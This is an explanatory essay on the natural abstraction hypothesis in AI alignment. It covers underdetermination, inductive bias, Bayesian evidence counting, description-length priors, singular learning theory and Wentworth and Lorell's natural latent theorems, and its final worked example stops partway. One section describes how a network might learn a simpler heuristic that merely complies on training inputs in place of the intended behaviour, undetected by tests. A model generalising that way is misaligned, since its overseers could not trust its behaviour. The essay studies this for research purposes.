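# Where data underdetermine concepts and a learner's inductive bias decides

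## The question and the terms it needs

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide range of learners in the same environment will come to use approximately the same concepts, and that many of these are concepts people already have, such as "tree" or "wheel". John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) as something that experiments and theorems could eventually check. The hypothesis matters to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, because a system that shares human concepts is easier to instruct. But several concepts may fit a learner's data equally well, and something other than the data then determines which one the learner acquires.

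Suppose two learners have studied the same million photographs of a northern forest, with every plant labelled "tree" or "not a tree". In those photographs, the plants with woody trunks are exactly the plants taller than a person. One learner has come to sort plants by wood and the other by height. Both label every photograph correctly, and an examiner could not tell them apart using new pictures from the same forest. Both then see a banana plant five metres tall, with a stem of tightly rolled leaf bases and no wood in it. The learner that sorts by height calls it a tree, and the one that sorts by wood does not.

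### Loss, data and bias

In machine learning, a *latent variable* is a variable inside a model that the model doesn't observe directly but uses to summarise and predict what it does observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die with an unknown bias. A model observes only the rolls, but given the bias, earlier rolls add nothing to its prediction of the next one. A *concept*, in this usage, is a latent variable, whether in a brain or in a network. One learner's concept of a tree is wood, and the other's is height.

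*Prediction loss* is a number that measures how bad a learner's predictions are. A common version is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.01 if that probability was 99 percent and about 4.6 if it was 1 percent. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps to reduce the average loss.

That average runs over the *training distribution*, meaning the situations from which the training examples come and how often each one turns up. If situation x has frequency p(x) and the learner's loss there is ℓ(x), training pushes down

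$$L = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x).$$

Suppose one photograph in ten thousand had shown a bonsai, which is woody but knee-high. The learner that sorts by height would have confidently misclassified it, with a loss of 4.6, but its average loss would have risen by only 0.00046. The banana plant has p(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the average loss, whatever the learner answers. Inputs that never or almost never appear in the training data are called *off-distribution*.

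The forest photographs *underdetermine* the concept, meaning that two or more concepts fit all the available data equally well but differ elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the idea with the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it leaves open one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, among other combinations. More generally, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. The entry notes that scientists rarely work by fitting curves to points, so the example shows little about physics. The comparison is much closer for neural networks, because training one amounts to fitting a function to a finite set of points.

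*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one of several solutions that fit its data equally well. The part that comes from the form of the network is the *architectural bias*. A network that processes images in small patches, for example, might pick up bark more readily than height, which takes the whole picture to judge. The random starting weights and the training procedure also contribute to inductive bias. Earlier training adds a *learned prior*, so a network already trained on a botany textbook would probably sort the trees in the forest by wood.

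### Grue and Quine's rival theories

In 1955, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented colour word, *grue*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if no one examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald a gemmologist has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two hypotheses conflict over the first emerald that anyone digs up after t.

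The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" doesn't disqualify it, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green". Goodman's own answer was entrenchment, an inductive bias by which people carry "green" forward because they have used it in far more past generalisations than "grue". Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, accepts that a past pattern can continue in many ways, which philosophers knew long before Goodman. He rejects the larger claim that no account of induction can tell the continuations apart, and argues that the perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies defeats that claim. The older problem of many possible continuations is enough to produce the disagreement about the banana plant.

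Looking at an emerald after t would settle Goodman's puzzle, but W. V. O. Quine held that physical theories could be "logically incompatible and empirically equivalent" (quoted in Bergström's *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*), so that no possible observation could show which was correct. He returned to the idea in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975). The usual illustration compares Newton's physics in a universe at rest with the same physics in a universe that drifts as a whole at a constant speed, since nobody inside could detect the drift.

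On Bergström's reading, Quine's thesis is narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies mainly to a total theory of the world, though smaller theories can be in the same position, and it excludes pairs of theories that differ only in wording. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin questioned its importance in 1991, arguing that new instruments change what people can observe, so later observations may distinguish theories that no one can tell apart today. Albert Einstein said in a 1918 address that any number of systems could in principle be equally well justified, but that in practice one had always proved superior to the rest. Defenders of natural abstraction hold a similar view about concepts.

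### Two ways for learners to differ

The banana plant and the drifting universe are different problems, and it helps to keep them apart.

Two learners can make the same predictions with different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell start with two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models assign the same probability to every possible value of the observations X. Alice's latent variables still need not resemble Bob's. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives the extreme case of a system that could encrypt its inputs, compute on what looks like noise, and decrypt its outputs with no loss in performance. No test of the system's behaviour on those observations would reveal the encryption.

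Two learners can also behave identically in training and differently elsewhere, as with the trees and the emeralds. More data would help here. A single labelled photograph of a banana plant, which is tall but not woody, would show whether the label depends on wood or height. But someone has to think of the banana plant beforehand, and nothing in the training distribution indicates that it is the case to check.

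Two models that make identical predictions can still act differently once someone attaches a goal to one of their internal variables. For example, two models might predict forest scenes equally well, including scenes with banana plants. One stores wood and height as separate variables, while the other stores two mixtures of them, from which wood and height can each be calculated. If an engineer finds the variable in each model that tracks trees most closely and tells the system to preserve whatever scores high on it, the two systems will preserve different plants.

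### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. He calls them abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility.

*Abstractability* is the claim that, for most systems in the physical world, the information that matters "far away" fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives the example of a wheel. Describing it atom by atom would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a handful, for things like shape and rotation, are enough to predict how it affects anything else. Wentworth's explanation is that noise and chaos destroy detail. If perfectly elastic balls bounce around in a box and an observer is even slightly uncertain about where they started, each collision amplifies the uncertainty. Before long the observer knows only the number of balls, their total energy and the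 volume of the box, which together form the summary.

*Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of learners will learn and use approximately the same summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate the reasoning with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, because those movements never affect the mouse in a way it could predict. An animal with quite different goals would need the same information, since only that information travels far enough to affect anything else.

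Convergence allows some minds to lack concepts that others have. People who have never encountered snow, for example, lack the concept of snow. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's breakdown, most learners acquire subsets of a common stock of concepts, and general-purpose learners can pick up the rest from very few examples when they encounter them. The stock also has to be roughly discrete. A model of a gear could track its rotational velocity and its temperature, or it could track a weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights gives a continuous range of slightly different concepts. The hypothesis implies that real learners use velocity and temperature rather than mixtures of the two. Otherwise, two learners could hold concepts that were arbitrarily close but not identical, and no number of examples would make clear which one a speaker meant.

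*Human-compatibility* is the claim that the summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. Wentworth's favourite evidence is that a baby learns "apple" from one or two examples. In the AXRP interview he estimates that a learner with no prior idea of what counts as a concept would need something like 2 to the power of a million labelled images to find the right classifier by brute force. The baby must therefore begin with strong expectations about which concepts are worth having a word for. This argument relies on inductive bias as heavily as the sceptic's does, but the two sides disagree about the source of the bias. On Wentworth's account it reflects structure in the world, which any capable learner would be driven to find. It could also reflect that babies and their parents have the same kind of brain.

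The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* takes the latter view about learners in general, and attributes nearly all convergence to similarities between the learners. Its main example is a thought experiment about a small game, in which a player moves a cursor over a grid of 36 black and white pixels and can flip the colour of any pixel. One program playing the game earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. An otherwise identical program earns points for making a white rim around a black central square. Both programs have to be short, so neither can list every pixel. The essay predicts that the first will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "rim" and "middle", although both face the same world through the same sensors.

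A reply posted under the essay makes the hypothesis more exact. Learners must face mostly the same environment, but they don't need the same senses if they are capable enough. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Learners don't need the same goals either, and a failure to converge across different goals and pressures would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. But the reply limits the full claim to learners that are under pressure to become generally capable and do become so. A program that plays one pixel game would use only a subset of the natural concepts. The class of minds that qualify is still vaguely defined. Chan, Lang and Jenner report Wentworth's working guess as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would cover both evolved brains and trained networks.

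A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguished a "useful" version of the hypothesis from a stronger "unique" one. In the useful version, there is a manageable number of good concepts, and an AI system that learns widely enough will have the human ones among its own. In the unique version, there is one natural way to carve up each phenomenon. The commenter believed the useful version but doubted the unique one, pointing to competing schools of thought in the sciences. If only the useful version is true, someone still has to work out which of the system's several tree-like variables matches the human concept of a tree.

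Alignment researchers want the hypothesis to be true because people state goals and instructions in human concepts. As Wentworth observes, people care about trees, cars and other people, and not directly about the quantum states that make them up. If capable systems reliably form variables for these things, much of the work of instructing those systems is finding the right variable and attaching the goal to it. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two favorable possibilities. If human values are themselves natural abstractions, even crude alignment methods could work. If human values are not, but many of the things people value are, researchers could at least expect to find simple representations of those things inside a network.

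### The argument against relying on it

The worry about natural abstraction has five premises.

1. Training on prediction forces learners to agree only where a mistake would cost them loss.
2. That cost shrinks as a situation becomes rarer in the training distribution, and it vanishes off-distribution.
3. Where the data do not separate two concepts, inductive bias settles which one a learner acquires.
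4. Inductive biases differ between network architectures, and between networks and people.
5. Many of the concepts that alignment needs are rare in the data, or depend on what someone cares about, or have to work off-distribution.

*Conclusion:* the guarantees that natural abstraction offers do not reach many of the concepts that alignment needs.

The conclusion is that agreement between learners isn't guaranteed. A person who accepts all five premises can still expect a good deal of agreement in practice. Two learners may end up with the same concept of harm because their biases happen to favor the same concept or because one of them learned from text that the other wrote. Wentworth and Lorell make the same distinction. They regard convergence as the normal outcome, citing how quickly children learn words and how often human-interpretable structure turns up in neural networks, but they wrote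 their theorems about "natural latents" because nobody had established when one learner could count on it.

A defender of the hypothesis can most easily dispute premises 1 and 2. The bonsai calculation treats the concept "tree" as if its only use were labelling photographs, but a natural concept has many uses. Wentworth describes natural abstractions as the information relevant to many different things in many different places. A learner that also has to predict which plants burn slowly, which float and which show rings when sawn through would make worse predictions every day if it had no variable for wood, even if it never saw a banana plant. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far prediction can determine a concept indirectly, through the cases where having the wrong concept does make predictions worse.

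Premise 4 requires that biases differ in ways that lead to different concepts, and that these differences persist even with the amount of data modern networks see. The commenter who doubted the unique version suggested one possible difference, which is that human perception seems to favour smooth boundaries between categories more than deep networks do. This may be why a change to an image that is too small to affect a person's answer can change a network's.

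Premise 5 groups three sorts of concept that do not always coincide. "Tree" is common and has little to do with anyone's values, but it can still fail off-distribution. *Value concepts*, such as harm, fairness and flourishing, are concepts whose correct application depends on what someone cares about. Another commenter on Wentworth's post thought the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, because human ideas of justice depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Wentworth answered that human needs influence which natural concepts people pick up, but that the concepts themselves remain discrete and unambiguous. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, have since disagreed over whether prediction determines value concepts at all. Words like "fair" and "harm" are very common in written language, so rarity alone cannot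 be the problem with them. The argument applies to these concepts only if all that text fits more than one version of fairness, just as a million photographs of a forest fitted both wood and height.

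## How much evidence it takes to overcome a learner's bias

A learner with a strong initial bias towards the wrong concept can still learn the right one if its data contain enough cases that distinguish the two. How much data it needs depends on how strong the bias is, how often such cases occur and how far each one shifts the odds. For a learner that follows the rules of probability exactly, simple arithmetic relates these quantities.

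### Counting evidence in bits

Take the two concepts from the forest photographs. Let W be the hypothesis that the labels follow wood, and H the hypothesis that they follow height. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of data, becomes a simple sum when it is written in logarithms of odds:

$$\log_2\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(H\mid D)}=\log_2\frac{P(W)}{P(H)}+\sum_i\log_2\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,W)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,H)}$$

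The left-hand side, the *posterior log-odds*, is the learner's preference after seeing the data D. The first term on the right, the *prior log-odds*, is its preference beforehand, which represents its inductive bias. Each term in the sum is the evidence from one photograph x with label y. The unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds. A bias of 20 bits against wood means the learner begins by treating height as about a million times more probable than wood.

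If the labels really do follow wood, the average evidence from a photograph is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the two predictions:

$$D(W\,\|\,H)=\sum_y P(y\mid x,W)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x,W)}{P(y\mid x,H)}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* includes a theorem that this quantity is never negative and is zero only when the two hypotheses give every outcome the same probability.

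Suppose that for a bonsai W gives the label "tree" a probability of 89 percent, to allow for careless labelling, while H hedges at 50 percent. The divergence is then half a bit, so 40 bonsais cancel a bias of 20 bits. If one photograph in a million shows a bonsai, the learner needs about 40 million photographs to reach even odds. Another 20 million bring the odds to about a thousand to one in favour of wood. In general, a bias of B bits needs about

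$$N\approx\frac{B}{p\,D}$$

examples, where p is the frequency of the separating cases and D is the average evidence from each. Individual runs scatter around this figure. A bonsai labelled "tree" supplies 0.83 bits for wood, but one labelled "not a tree" supplies 2.2 bits against it, so after 40 bonsais the total falls between 14 and 26 bits only about two times in three.

The evidence needed to overcome a bias grows with the logarithm of the odds, so a learner that began at a trillion to one against wood would need only twice as many photographs as one that began at a million to one. Confident mistakes also take few examples to correct. If each hypothesis assigns 99 percent probability to its own answer, each photograph of a bonsai supplies about 6.5 bits of evidence, and four are enough to overcome the million-to-one bias.

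A single well-chosen observation can supply far more than that. Einstein's general relativity implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, while Newton's theory implied half as much if light has gravitational mass. Two British expeditions measured the bending during the solar eclipse of 1919. The revised version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calculates that Arthur Eddington's measurement favoured Einstein's theory by 15 to 1, or about 4 bits, and Andrew Crommelin's by about 58 bits. The second figure is fragile because it assumes that measurement errors follow a normal curve even more than nine standard deviations from the centre. The astronomers knew which two theories they wanted to separate, and they travelled to make an observation for which the predictions differed. A network that learns from a fixed set of examples can't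 choose its observations, so it gets such evidence only if the data happen to include it.

If the two hypotheses agree on every example, D is zero and the log-odds never change. A 20-bit bias is still 20 bits after a million more photographs of the same forest. The same encyclopedia entry points out that anyone can invent a rival hypothesis that implies all the known evidence, and that only its low prior probability can exclude it.

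In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. The researchers then gave the network openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so have probability zero in training. On average, the network still made the numbers match in 43.7 percent of cases. Two other networks, whose extra training either helped or hindered this matching, reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings but matched the numbers at very different rates. The loss on ordinary strings therefore did not constrain this behaviour, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7 percent to inductive bias.

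They also proved a result for openings that are merely very rare. If a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, then for any KL divergence, however small, there is another model within that distance that gets sufficiently long prompts of this kind wrong.

Defenders of natural abstraction can take some encouragement from the arithmetic for rare cases that do occur. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, so 40 million examples is comparatively few. If each occurrence supplies half a bit of evidence, an ideal learner with ten trillion examples would overcome the 20-bit bias on any distinction that came up more than about four times in a trillion. A trained network may extract much less from each rare case.

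### When different priors lead to the same predictions

Statisticians say that priors "wash out" when enough data make the starting point irrelevant. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong version in 1962, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with worked simulations, sets out in detail. Two agents with different priors P and Q watch the same endless stream of data. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the rest of the stream:

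$$d_n=\sup_A\bigl|P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\bigr|$$

If Q gives probability zero to every event that P gives probability zero, then Q gives probability one to d shrinking to zero. For both agents to be sure of merging, the condition must hold in both directions, so the two priors must give probability zero to the same events. The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave to the data so far. Under the condition, this ratio settles at a finite positive value. New data then hardly change it, which can happen only if the agents already predict nearly the same future.

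In QuantEcon's simulation, two agents watch a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. One begins by expecting 11 percent heads and the other 89 percent. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. On the whole of the future they agree less well, and d has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. There is still some question, such as whether the long-run share of heads will exceed a particular value, on which their answers differ by 23 percentage points. In this example d shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so halving it takes four times as many. (Strictly, the simulated coin lies outside the theorem, because both agents gave probability zero to a bias of exactly 65 percent. A separate result covers that case.)

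Now suppose that one agent is certain the coin lands heads half the time and the other is certain it lands heads 60 percent of the time. Any finite record of flips is possible on both views, but the agents disagree completely about the long-run frequency, so d stays at 1 however many flips they see. A network whose form prevents it from representing some distinction is in a similar position, since no data can raise a probability that starts at zero.

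The theorem covers rare cases as well as common ones, because it applies to events that span the endless future, which can include every later appearance of a bonsai. It doesn't cover the banana plant, which never appears in the stream. It also doesn't constrain how either agent arrives at its forecasts, so their opinions would merge even if their latent variables were unrelated, as those of Wentworth and Lorell's Alice and Bob may be. Reizinger and colleagues add that this matters in practice for networks, because two sets of weights can produce exactly the same predictions yet respond differently to further training on the same data.

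### What the choice of language costs

The 20 bits in the calculation were an assumption, but a bias can be derived from description length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The essay *The coding theorem* proves that a universal computer running a random program outputs a given string with probability of about 2^(-K), where K is the string's complexity. Under a prior of this kind, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability.

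The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two suitably general languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

A programmer can run a V program in U by putting an interpreter for V in front of it, which adds only the interpreter's length. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, trace the idea to Ray Solomonoff, who called this prefix "translation instructions", and to Andrei Kolmogorov. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a language non-arbitrarily, but he guessed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes.

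A difference of a few hundred bits in description length hardly matters for a novel, but it can decide which of two concepts a learner prefers. Suppose one language describes wood in 100 bits and height in 120, while another takes 115 bits for wood and 105 for height. Each description changes by only 15 bits, but a learner that favors shorter descriptions goes from a 20-bit preference for wood to a 10-bit preference for height. Whether this matters depends on how often the data separate the two concepts. If each separating example provides half a bit of evidence against the preferred concept, an ideal learner needs roughly 40 such examples to reach even odds in the first language and 20 in the second.

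| How often separating cases occur | Bias of 20 bits | Bias of 300 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One example in ten | 400 | 6,000 |
| One in a thousand | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| One in a million | 40 million | 600 million |
| Never | No number is enough | No number is enough |

When a structure is common in the data, a learner sees enough evidence to overcome a 300-bit bias almost at once. But if a distinction comes up only ten times in the whole training set, the data supply just 5 bits of evidence, so the learner's language determines which concept it learns.

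A principle that singled out the right language would help. Bauwens and colleagues examine one candidate, requiring a language to satisfy Solomonoff's stricter condition as well as Kolmogorov's. They prove that this doesn't narrow the choice of complexity function under the basic definition of complexity, because every function produced by a language that meets Kolmogorov's condition is also produced by one that meets both. Applying these ideas to minds involves an analogy, since neither a brain nor a neural network is a programming language. The theorem gives no figure for the distance between a brain and a neural network, which is the figure a defender of natural abstraction would most like to know.

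### Free energy and the simpler solution

A network has no program length, but it does have weights, and the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out what Bayesian learning does with them. His *singular learning theory* deals with models in which many settings of the weights produce the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. It compares regions of weight space, each surrounding one solution, by their *free energy*. This is the negative logarithm of the total weight that prior and data together give the region, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. After n examples it is approximately

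$$F_n\approx n\,\ell+\lambda\ln n,$$

where ℓ is the average loss of the solution and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures its complexity. The units here are nats, which come from natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

λ measures how quickly the part of the region with a loss within ε of the best shrinks as ε gets smaller. Its volume scales roughly as ε to the power λ, so halving ε leaves half the volume when λ = 1, but only about one part in 2,000 when λ = 11. Complex solutions therefore need more precise weights than simple ones. After n examples, the learner can detect differences in average loss of about 1/n. Setting ε to 1/n gives a volume of about n to the power of minus λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is the second term of the formula.

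A simple solution with a higher loss therefore beats a complex, more accurate one as long as

$$\frac{n}{\ln n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell},$$

where Δλ is the extra complexity of the accurate solution and Δℓ the extra loss of the simple one. Suppose the simple solution loses one nat in one case per million and the accurate one has a λ that is larger by 10. The right-hand side is then 10 million, and the accurate solution takes the lead at about 190 million examples. Had the separating cases occurred once in a thousand examples, it would have done so at about 117,000. Making the cases a thousand times rarer thus multiplies the data needed by more than 1,600, because the penalty for complexity keeps growing while the learner waits.

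Because of that growth, the bias gets stronger with more data even when the two solutions never disagree on it. The bias in the earlier calculation stayed at 20 bits, but here, with a gap of 10 in λ, each doubling of the data adds another 10 bits in favour of the simpler solution. More photographs of the same forest would strengthen the learner's preference for whichever concept has the lower λ.

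Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this trade-off to alignment. They imagine developers who specify good behaviour so completely, with a constitution and thousands of pages of detail, that the intended behaviour is the single best fit to the training data. Following the specification accurately may require many contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions. A heuristic that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler, and with finite data the learner may select it despite its higher loss. With enough data the learner selects the intended solution, but the amount needed depends on the differences in loss and complexity between the two solutions, which the developers don't know. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that developers often compress finished models to run on phones or robots, which tends to trade accuracy for simplicity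 again.

They conclude that alignment needs a science of how data shape a network's internal structure, because tests of the finished model may not reveal the problem.

The argument shows that the failure is possible, but it includes no estimate of λ for an aligned or a misaligned solution in any real system. A defender of natural abstraction can dispute which solution is simpler. If a network already has a variable for harm because predicting ordinary text requires one, using that variable may add little complexity. A collection of heuristics that matches it on most inputs could have a higher λ, in which case the trade-off would favour the intended concept.

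### Whether trained networks resemble Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to all hypotheses at once. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network, instead adjusts a single set of weights, using a small random batch of examples at each step. SGD could in principle be biased toward some hypotheses in ways that their posterior probabilities don't reflect.

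The most direct test comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They took a small classification task with two possible labels, such as sorting images of handwritten digits into two groups. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starting weights, stopping each when it classified all the training examples correctly. Then they recorded its answers on a set of test examples as a string of zeros and ones and counted how often each string came up. For comparison, they estimated how often the same string would come up if one drew the weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training set. That second frequency is the Bayesian posterior probability. Among functions f that fit the training set S perfectly, it depends only on the prior:

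$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

The two frequencies agreed closely for several network designs, on images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. The posterior probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the most probable functions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training, in how the network's weights map to functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, found similar agreement on simple logical functions, but also possible signs that SGD sometimes diverges from random sampling.

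These results support premise 3, since they involve many functions that fit the same training data and a prior that decides between them. But Mingard and colleagues calculated the posterior with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser and the batch size. They also compared functions only by their answers on test examples from the same datasets. Two networks that gave the same answers on those examples could still have disagreed about an image unlike any in the dataset.

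Theory supplies part of an explanation. With small steps and small batches, the randomness of the batches acts like thermal noise. Under further assumptions about that noise, set out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD would eventually visit weights in proportion to a version of the Bayesian posterior whose sharpness depends on the noise level, though actual training may stop long before then. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves that a related noisy process drifts towards solutions that are simple in Watanabe's sense, with a pull that grows very strong near them, even though there is little reason in advance to expect local search to prefer such solutions. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so it does not cover the many networks whose activation functions have a kink.

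For the free-energy trade-off, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their prompt. During training, the networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, and later moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated λ. The formula predicts this order if training steps stand in for n. The simpler solution also generalised better, so the experiment is not evidence that simplicity favours bad behaviour.

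The link between Bayesian theory and SGD remains unproven for large networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages of SGD training. Much of the recent empirical work, listed in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), samples weights close to those that training has already found. This can measure a solution's complexity, but it can't explain why training reached that solution rather than another. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) invites mathematicians to work on open problems and has a section on which algorithm training selects among the many that fit the data.

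The figures of 40 million and 190 million examples therefore depend on how closely SGD follows the Bayesian calculation, and for a large language model they could be far too high or far too low. The banana plant case doesn't depend on how closely SGD follows the calculation, because SGD changes the weights only in response to loss on the examples it receives.

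## What redundancy guarantees: the natural latent theorems

Blackwell and Dubins proved that enough shared data can make two learners' forecasts converge, but the learners' internal variables may still have nothing in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner, Alice, can be sure that the latent variable of another learner, Bob, determines hers, without knowing which variable Bob uses. They prove that she can be sure exactly when her variable satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

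### The two conditions

The agents observe two things, X₁ and X₂, which are usually parts of the world separated in space or time. Alice's model and Bob's model, written M^A and M^B, give every pair of values the same probability:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid M^A)=P(X_1,X_2\mid M^B)$$

The agents may disagree about other things they observe, but they have to divide this part of the world into the same X₁ and X₂.

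Each agent's latent variable Λ must also account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that the two observables are independent once Λ is known. This condition is called *mediation*.

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word in a sequence is then either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and either "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Someone who doesn't know the topic learns a lot about the second word, X₂, from the first, X₁, because "cat" rules out "hammer" and "saw". Once they know the topic, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so the topic mediates between the words.

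*Redundancy* means that either observable alone is enough to work out the latent variable, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The topic passes this test too, since either word gives it away. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Many variables satisfy only one of the two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The first word is trivially a mediator, because once X₁ is known, it can no longer vary with X₂. But it isn't redundant, because nobody can tell from the second word whether the first was "cat" or "dog". The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant across small patches of its frame, but it may not mediate between them, because the patches also share the lighting.

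Real cases rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the theorems allow for errors measured in bits. The *entropy* of a variable, H(Λ), is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value, and H(Λ | X) is the average number still needed after seeing X. The redundancy error for an observable X is H(Λ | X), which is zero if X determines Λ. The mediation error is a KL divergence that measures how much information X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once Λ is known.

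### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem concerns two latent variables over the same observables. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′.

The exact case has a short proof. Given a value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ alone is independent of anything calculated from X₂ alone. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, so they always match. Two independent quantities always match only if neither varies, just as two separately tossed coins always match only if both are certain to land the same way. So Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

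With errors, the result becomes

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2,$$

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the redundancy errors of Λ′ for the two observables. To see why, suppose Λ is known and someone then looks at X₁. At most ε₁ bits of uncertainty about Λ′ remain after that, so the question is how much X₁ could have removed. It can't have revealed more about Λ′ than it reveals about X₂ and Λ′ together. About X₂ it reveals only ε_med bits, and once X₂ is known at most ε₂ bits of Λ′ are left for it to reveal.

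### What Alice can guarantee

Suppose Alice's latent variable is natural, and therefore redundant. Bob's is a mediator by assumption, so it is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever mediator he uses.

The converse relies on the fact that X₁ is always a mediator, so Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable. Alice's guarantee covers this choice only if her variable is a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that, without further restrictions on Bob, natural latents are the only mediators for which Alice can have such a guarantee.

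In the word example, Alice can safely use the topic. If Bob also stores the topic, their variables match, and if he stores the whole first word, that word determines the topic. But if Alice stores the first word and Bob stores only the topic, Bob's variable doesn't determine whether Alice's is "cat" or "dog".

The guarantee holds in only one direction, since Bob's variable may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. If Bob's variable is natural too, each determines the other. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains its information. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it contains the information in every other redundant variable.

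### Temperature, and a coin with two batches of flips

The standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Its temperature satisfies redundancy because any small chunk of the gas that still contains a huge number of molecules gives a very precise estimate of it. It satisfies mediation because collisions scramble the details, so once the temperature is known, the exact motions in one chunk provide almost no information about those in another some distance away. Similarly, if a system conserves one quantity over time and thoroughly scrambles everything else, that quantity is approximately a natural latent between the system's early and late states.

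Wentworth and Lorell also work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

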